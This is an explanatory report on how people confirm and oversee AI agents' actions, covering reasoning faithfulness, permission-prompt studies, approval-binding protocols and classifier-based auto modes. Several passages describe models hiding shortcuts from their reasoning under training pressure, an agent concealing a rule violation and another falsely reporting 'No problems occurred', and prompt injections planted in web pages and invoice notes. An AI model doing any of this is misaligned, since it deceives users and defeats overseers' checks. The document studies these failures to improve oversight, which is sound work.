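*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reasoning models often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases where they used it. In a 2026 test of twelve openly available models, faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's training predicted its score better than its size did. The same paper cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

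These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and methods. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that results also depend on the classifier that decides whether a chain of thought is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but that work used only one kind of hint.

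The main danger for a confirmation step is that the agent's stated reason leaves something out. An agent might write, "I recommend this hotel because it is close to your meeting", without mentioning that it also came across a web page with instructions for AI agents to recommend that hotel. The user can confirm on a map that the hotel is close, but nothing in the explanation would lead them to ask about the web page.

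### What happens when developers penalise written reasoning

A model that is penalised in training for writing about misbehaving can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does. If staying silent is easier, training can remove the evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

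Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to how often terms related to such shortcuts appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions are a good guide to how many it took later:

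| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts than before the training, and about four times as many without mentioning them. But the number it mentioned would fall by about 10 percent, so someone who counted only those might conclude that the training was working.

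Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The rise in shortcuts may have had another cause, since a model can get better at gaming its scores as training continues. The first run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released.

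The result agrees with earlier work at OpenAI, which found that models under enough training pressure learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi summarises this work and argues that developers should never train on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. That is hard to guarantee in practice. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward system while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, and the same error affected two other models. The exposure doesn't prove that those models learned to hide anything, but it makes the absence of bad intentions in their written reasoning less reassuring.

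### Why written reasoning is still useful evidence

An incomplete account can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues), OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another for shortcuts in coding tasks. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

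Google's figures also support reading the model's reasoning. The model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts before the accidental penalty had taken effect, and still mentioned almost two-thirds at the end. Similarly, the Gemini 3 agent that broke a rule concealed the violation in its reply to the user but discussed it openly in its reasoning.

These rates are much higher than many from the tests with hints. One likely reason is that a model can follow a hint without writing about it, but may have to work out a complicated shortcut in writing. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research that found chains of thought more faithful when a model needed them to complete its task. By that reasoning, an agent's notes on a difficult programming task deserve more trust than its explanation for choosing between two flights, because it could have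 chosen a flight without writing notes.

An agent's admission that it plans to do something is better evidence of what it will do than its silence. If its reasoning includes a plan to delete a folder without asking, that is a good reason to stop it, even if some such plans come to nothing. But an agent may also delete the folder without mentioning deletion in its reasoning.

The person approving an action often can't see this evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 11.5 percent of the sessions they studied. The text was typically about 40 characters long, which suggests the software had recorded summaries rather than the full reasoning. In most sessions, a user would have had to rely on the agent's plans and messages.

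## What must a confirmation show, and how is it tied to the action?

A confirmation should show the exact action, its effect and the instruction the action has to satisfy, using details from a record that the agent did not write. In an experiment with 80 people, such prompts reduced approvals of harmful actions from 55 to 24 percent, although people took about twice as long to decide. The surrounding software then has to ensure that the action it carries out is the one the person saw.

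### Prompts that nobody can judge

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, such as by wiping a drive or leaking login details. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information users needed to make an informed decision. A few reports involved both problems.

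Some permission prompts are too dense to read. For example, when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to replace one word in a file, it asked permission to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the file for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future, although that command can rewrite any file the user is able to change.

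Short prompts can be just as opaque. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that builds a program using a malicious component from the internet. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the component reads the user's secret login key and changes the computer's settings.

These counts don't show how common each problem is, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. In 83 of the 290 reports, someone described a weakness without demonstrating harm. An AI agent labelled most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its labels by hand.

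### The auditor and the raw invoices

A prompt can be short, clear and accurate but still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

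Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To spot a problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases, based on four principles:

- Restate what the user wanted. The prompt quotes the restriction "summary totals only" word for word, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
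- Show the exact action. The tool, the file and the recipient come from software that records the agent's tool calls, and not from the agent's description of them. If any of these details change after the review, the software checks again.
- State the combined effect. Just above the buttons, the prompt says, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the agent would send it to the auditor.
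- Let the user check each claim. The user can open the records of the steps in which the agent selected the rows and created the file. If part of the record is missing, the prompt shows the gap.

The prompt doesn't include a warning that sending the file would break the rule, so the user has to notice that raw rows are not summary totals. This is easy when both phrases are on the screen. As with the message "Overwrite file: public?", the user can make a comparison instead of a judgement.

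To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
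| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by only 6, which suggests that the extra facts helped people tell the two apart. Part of the effect may be that people became warier of all requests.

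The benefit of organising the facts better is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the organised prompt and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised prompt, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a nine in ten chance that organising the facts better helped at all. Only 20 people used each interface, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Still, people decided about five seconds faster with the organised prompt, so it is probably the better way to present the same facts.

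When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the organised prompt, the same as with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before reaching the one the agent wants to send.

The volunteers saw only accurate statements, but in practice software has to work out the effect of each action. In a separate test of 120 harmful actions, Hossain and colleagues' software identified 107, missed 7 and flagged 6 as having too little evidence to decide. It detected 86 percent of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a complete record, and 64 percent when it had a partial one. A user who trusts the prompt may be worse off when it omits a harmful effect. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

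Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and reviewing them was the volunteers' only task, so they probably caught more than people would in ordinary use. Harmful requests are also rarer there. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the rates and times in the table still applied, each additional harmful request caught with the organised prompt would take about 15 more hours of reading than with the plain one, and people would refuse about 190 more harmless requests. The organised prompt is worthwhile before an agent sends a company's files to an outsider, but not for every command a coding agent runs.

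### Clear displays and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. All participants worked for a large technology company, and most had some experience with agents.

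The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. It gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

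In the second study, people judged finished answers using three shorter displays. They spotted incorrect answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, so this ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's method looked reasonable, but a reasonable method doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

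The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

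Two more correct judgements out of 48 could easily be chance, but the study is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The gain in speed is also uncertain. The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, although its interval only just excludes zero. People who miss an error may look again before paying if they still have doubts, but probably won't if they feel confident.

The false confidence may have arisen because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. The invoice prompt used recorded tool calls instead, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that organised prompt than with the log. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the source of the facts caused the different results, but presenting an agent's own claims tidily seems likely to make false claims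 more convincing.

The checklist did have one feature that a confirmation should borrow, a list of the choices the agent had made without asking. Participants particularly liked this. For the aquarium, one such choice was to assume that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. In the flight example, "I assumed you want business class" would draw the user's attention to the mistake, but an agent that thinks the user has already settled the matter might not list it as an assumption.

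People also have trouble telling a flawed plan from a sound one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and three of its six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed plan and between 81 and 97 percent trusted each sound one, depending on the task and group.

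Some of the flaws were hard to see. One plan put two currency trades into a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. People had learned this rule in a tutorial, but it is easy to forget. Trusting a flawed plan also sometimes worked, since the one for the credit card bill still led to the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened.

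### Making the person produce something

A prompt can require more than a click, such as typing the amount or the recipient's name. Whether this helps probably depends on whether the user copies the answer or supplies it themselves.

Suppose a user wants to pay a builder $1,200 and the agent prepares a payment of $12,000. If the prompt shows $12,000 and asks the user to type it, the user can copy the figure without checking whether it is right. Raskin had the same worry about a game that made players type a character's name before deleting it. Typing may slow people down at first, but they can get used to copying a number just as they get used to clicking "OK".

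The prompt could instead hide the agent's figure and ask, "How much do you want to pay?" When the user types 1,200, the software finds that the amounts differ and stops the payment. Because the software makes the comparison, this works even if the user is barely concentrating. Habit is also less dangerous, since a user who types the usual amount without thinking will still trigger a mismatch if the agent has prepared an unusual one. The user's answer is also independent of the agent's, unlike the second nurse's answer in a primed double check.

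However, the user has to know the answer beforehand. A traveller who can't predict the exact fare can still enter a maximum, but a developer who doesn't know which folders are safe to delete can't enter anything useful.

The experiment by He and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about active responses, because it let half of the participants edit the assistant's plans. Of these 121 people, 104 edited at least one plan, but their trust was no better matched to the quality of the plans. Editing the plan with the two currency trades raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also edited plans that needed no changes. The original plan for setting an alarm was correct and succeeded 95 percent of the time without human involvement. When people could edit the plan but not the later actions, the success rate was 75 percent.

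Half of the participants could also replace individual actions and fill in the details by hand, which is closer to typing an amount or a recipient. They did this 445 times. It clearly improved results only for the trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, the success rate for that trip rose from 6 to 23 percent.

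These results suggest that extra effort doesn't guarantee a better check. They don't show that typing an amount is useless, because correcting an unfamiliar program is much harder than filling in one box. But Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting a suggestion, can reduce overreliance on AI.

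A single session is too short to show whether typing becomes a habit. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks and occasionally plant a wrong amount or recipient. They should test copying the answer separately from supplying it, since a failure of one would be little evidence about the other.

### How CHEQ binds an approval

Without binding, the action that the software carries out can differ from the one the person approved, as Hossain and colleagues note. CHEQ, the protocol that Rosenberg and colleagues drafted in July 2025, is a proposal for preventing this. It gives the job of asking for approval to the company that will carry out the action, working with a separate confirmation server. For a flight, the process has six steps:

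1. The user tells the agent to book. The model writes a tool call with the flight and date, and the agent's software sends it to the airline.
2. The airline's server recognises that the request comes from an agent and applies a rule, for instance that flights over $100 need confirmation. It accepts the request but does not book anything yet.
3. The airline sends back a set of links, one of which opens the confirmation server in the user's browser. The user logs in there.
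4. The confirmation server fetches the details directly from the airline and displays them. The airline has signed them digitally, so any later change would be detectable.
5. The user accepts or rejects the booking. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the document to the airline.
6. The airline makes the booking, and the agent collects the result.

A digital signature is a code calculated from a document with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the code, but anyone can check that it matches the document. The signatures therefore show which details the user approved, and the airline can keep them in case the user later denies agreeing. The protocol also has to prevent an agent from reusing an old approval.

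The language model neither writes the confirmation nor passes on the user's answer. If the model has misunderstood the conversation, the mistake appears on the screen as part of the real order. This is safer than relying on the agent's account, since agents' reports of their work are often wrong.

But binding doesn't ensure that the user sees the detail that matters. The draft's sample confirmation includes the flight number, date, price and a description of the route, but not the cabin class, which the agent got wrong in the draft's opening example. A user could approve this confirmation, and the airline could carry out exactly that order, without anyone noticing the mistake unless the price revealed it.

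The airline also has to know it is dealing with an agent. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several clues, such as the account or internet address the request comes from. An agent that uses the airline's ordinary website through the user's browser might look like the user and never trigger the confirmation.

The user must also trust whoever runs the confirmation server. Rosenberg and colleagues expect many companies to run their own, but they also want to let users choose an independent provider. An independent server would give users one place to review everything they have approved. It would still depend on the airline for the facts, including the wording that describes the flight.

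CHEQ never became a standard. The first draft left the details of the signatures "TBD", and a renamed version that Rosenberg and colleagues published in October 2025 has since expired. Any company that accepts orders from agents could still use CHEQ's main idea without the protocol, by asking the user to confirm on the company's own website.

The same draft includes a way to keep important details from the agent. An agent could ask a bank to start a transfer without giving an amount or an account number. The bank would open its own page for the user to enter both, and the agent would learn only that the transfer had gone through. This is an active response in which the user supplies the details, with no figure from the agent to copy or compare. The agent therefore can't invent an account number, though the user can still mistype one.

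### Payment codes and mandates

Banks in the European Union already use a limited form of binding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires it when a customer has to prove their identity for an online payment, for example with a password and a phone. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the identity check must produce a code specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept it only once.

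This protects the payment but not the rest of the order. If the user approves a ticket for 8 August and the agent orders one for the 9th at the same price, the code is still valid because the amount and the payee haven't changed. The rule for batches is looser, because it ties the code only to the total amount and the list of payees. If a user approves $900 to one supplier and $100 to another, the agent could swap the two amounts and the code would still be valid. A bank could tie the code to each payee's amount, but the rule doesn't require it.

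Banks may also skip the check for some payments, including online payments of up to €30 within a running limit, payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. These exemptions save people from confirming routine payments, but an agent could make several small wrong purchases before the bank asked the customer to confirm one.

Another exemption covers payments that a merchant initiates, such as a monthly subscription charge. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that an agent's purchases would not qualify under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, because a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment. A customer could still give the merchant itself a standing authorisation. Berryman's argument is one practitioner's reading of a text that is not yet law. The Council of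 the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

Newer systems try to tie the confirmation to the purchase as well as the payment. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, notes that today's payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout. Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the alliance. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Its specification has one mandate for the contents of the checkout and a linked one for the payment, each with a receipt.

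In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate must contain the complete checkout, including the merchant's signature. The protocol's documentation calls this a nested binding because the shopping platform's signature covers the merchant's. According to an Eco guide, the merchant then checks that the order matches the checkout it created. If the checkout includes the travel date, the agent can't use the mandate for a different day.

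AP2 also lets an agent buy something while the user is away, such as limited tickets the moment they go on sale. Google added this in a version that PPC Land dates to 28 April 2026. The user signs limits in advance, such as which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy, and so approves a range of purchases instead of a particular one. A mandate for "a flight from Newark to Madrid on 8 August for up to $4,000" would allow the $3,900 business-class ticket. To rule it out, the user would have to specify coach or set a lower limit.

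Suppose the user wanted to fly on 8 August. The table shows whether each system would let the agent buy a ticket for the 9th at the same price:

| System | What the approval covers | Could the agent buy the wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | The action and the details listed with it | Not if the list includes the date |
| EU payment code | The amount and the payee | Yes |
| AP2, with the user present | The full checkout and the payment | Not if the checkout includes the date |
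| AP2, with the user away | The limits that the user signed | Only if the limits allow it |

Banks and card companies may also need to know what the user authorised, because they have to settle disputes. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to give them that information. A signed mandate would help establish whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but it can't show that the user read it before signing.

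### Checking the result

A correct order can still have the wrong result. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, a participant used the agent to order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two.

A second loop can catch this kind of error. After the action, a person or a program compares the result with the original request. The evidence should come from where the change was supposed to happen, such as the cart, the airline's booking page or the bank account. An action log can show that the agent clicked "add to cart", but it may not show whether the shop added the item. Similarly, air traffic controllers watch an aircraft on radar after its pilot has read back an instruction.

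CHEQ leaves this loop partly open. After the booking, the airline sends the result to the agent, whose model writes the user a congratulatory message, so the user again depends on the agent's account. An e-mail directly from the airline, listing the date and cabin class, would be better evidence.

Agents often fail to detect damage they have caused. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the file reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how it reacted. One agent erased a file and then reported, "No problems occurred". Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports that recorded when they noticed it. The true share is probably lower, because people don't report losses they haven't noticed.

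A user who notices the damage may not be able to repair it. Users could not fully recover their files in 40 percent of the cases where the reports gave the outcome. A check after the action is therefore much more useful if the software has kept a way to undo it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees the changed files and can keep working, while the originals stay as they were. After each command, the software saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and keeps or discards them.

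This solves the problem of the opaque build command, whose effects neither the user nor the agent may know before it runs. Afterwards, the software can list the files the command changed or deleted, so the user can judge its actual effects instead of a prediction.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, agents left the changes in place because they seemed to fit the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99 percent) and needed less input from users.

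The final review is still a confirmation step, and a user can approve a list of 60 changed files without reading it. But the user does one review instead of answering dozens of prompts, and the list describes effects instead of commands. The software could also help by listing deletions and changes outside the project first.

Holding changes back works only for effects that the software controls. Once an agent has read a secret key, the user can't undo it, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. After a purchase, the second loop can still prevent further mistakes if it runs before the agent does anything else. A user who finds the wrong date on the airline's booking page may have to pay to change the ticket, but can stop the agent from booking a hotel for the same wrong date.

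## What is a person's approval for once software reviews the actions?

When software reviews an agent's actions, a person's approval adds little as a second check on routine commands. It still serves to settle what the person wants and to authorise the few actions that could do serious damage. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers' refusals would have raised that total to only 943.

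Developers have two main ways to make agents ask for approval less often. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so a bad command does less damage. A classifier checks individual actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working and can connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any private file it can read, and one that could change any file might remove the limit on internet access. The operating system enforces both limits, even on programs that a command starts, so nobody has to predict what an opaque build command will do.

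According to Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. But an agent in a sandbox can still ruin the project it is working on. The sandbox also covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The agent's file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it.

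Sandboxes are especially useful for people who can't judge a command. Anthropic expects most developers to understand what they are approving, but not most users of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork therefore runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer from which the code can't reach most of the user's files, whatever the user approves.

### A classifier instead of a prompt

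A sandbox can't distinguish good actions from bad ones among those it allows. Claude Code's auto mode tries to do so with a classifier, which is also a language model. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without review, but most other actions go to the classifier first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action.

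The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked about 850, and the two stages together about 40. Anthropic treats all of these as false alarms. However, the second stage releases some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6 percent with the filter alone to 17 percent with both stages. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

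When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. In Anthropic's example, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked that choice because the role went far beyond the request.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

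Requests that follow a block deserve more attention than ordinary prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, nearly one in five would be dangerous, which is probably often enough to keep them reading.

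Auto mode spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. A new version had extended this default by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described the change in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default now covers interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, but organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law still start sessions with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

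### How Codex does it

OpenAI's Codex runs its main agent in a sandbox and has a separate agent review any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They want a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

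They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved it | 713 |
| Reviewer refused it and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused it and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. The exact ratio depends on the task and the sandbox's settings.

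In artificial tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of the actions it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security. They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

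In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, and automatic review was optional, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists the stricter settings that the company's own staff use, which turn on automatic review and require Codex to stay in the sandbox.

### Harm in real sessions

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in a comparison of real sessions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a database in use.

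Harm at least that severe, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work in which an agent could damage a live system, so they would look more dangerous even if users reviewed the actions well.

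The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the order could reverse across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions. The order would reverse whenever the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is possible, since Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default, according to Vorwerck, and a longer session has more chances to trigger a flag. But a longer session also gets more work done, so equal harm per session could mean less harm per task.

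Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, the number of sessions, or how accurately the model graded them. The result is some reassurance that auto mode didn't make real work much more dangerous, but it is weak evidence that switching from manual approval would cut serious harm by more than half.

### What the person adds

The experiment with paid testers allows a cleaner comparison, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier stopped 937 commands, and the testers stopped six that it missed, which raised the share stopped by 0.6 of a percentage point. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the commands it missed, raising the total to only 90.5 percent.

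Six extra refusals for every 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 175. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer would have to review about 175,000 commands to stop one that the classifier would have allowed. At 12.8 seconds per command, the time a read-back took in the hospital laboratories, the review would take more than 600 hours.

A more careful reviewer would add much more. Yan's participants caught about 60 percent of the bad actions they saw. Someone who did as well on the classifier's misses would raise the total caught to about 1,007 commands (95.6 percent) and would need about 54 hours of reading for each extra one. Those hours are worth spending if they save a company's database. However, commands that get past the classifier may be harder to recognise than the ones in Yan's experiment, and few people could read 15,000 commands, nearly all harmless, without losing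 concentration. Personal review is therefore more promising for a short list of high-stakes actions than for every command.

### Objections to automatic review

Willison noted that the classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic has reported results from tests it arranged with two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried artificial attacks on the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* describes a successful attack on auto mode that an outside security blog published on 26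 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic reported these results.

In the article announcing the new default, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure rather than rely on the classifier alone.

A more basic objection is that only the principal knows what they wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts missing from the conversation, which no model can supply, however capable it becomes. The classifier's mistakes support this: Anthropic found that in most of the overreaching actions it let through, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For example, a classifier may mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) for permission to overwrite the project's shared history. If asked, the user could say in a few seconds whether they had meant that.

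Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, writing that none of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code leaves most such decisions to a language model by default. Their point about missing facts still holds, but it applies to fewer actions than they suggest, because an agent can often infer what a developer wants from earlier messages and from the project itself.

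Auto mode may also remove some of the questions that only the principal can answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. In the flight example, a user who hadn't decided between business class and coach would be wise to tell the agent to ask.

Users can state limits in advance, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But it rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so it can lose one if the software shortens the conversation to save space. Summer Yue believed that this kind of shortening had also caused her email agent to lose her instruction to wait. The documentation recommends a permanent rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

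Some users still personally approve actions that affect other people. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they aren't a representative sample. But their exceptions are sensible, because it is easier for a classifier to judge whether a message leaks a password than whether the sender would want to put it that way to a colleague.

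### Who takes the blame?

A person who approves actions without much control over them can be blamed when something goes wrong. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

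One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them by indicating that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve.

Permission prompts can put an agent's user in a similar position. If a developer approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones, the record will show that they agreed to it. A signed approval would make that record harder to dispute, but it wouldn't show that the developer had read the prompt. A company can't fairly treat the click as proof that the user was in control when its own experiment found that 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

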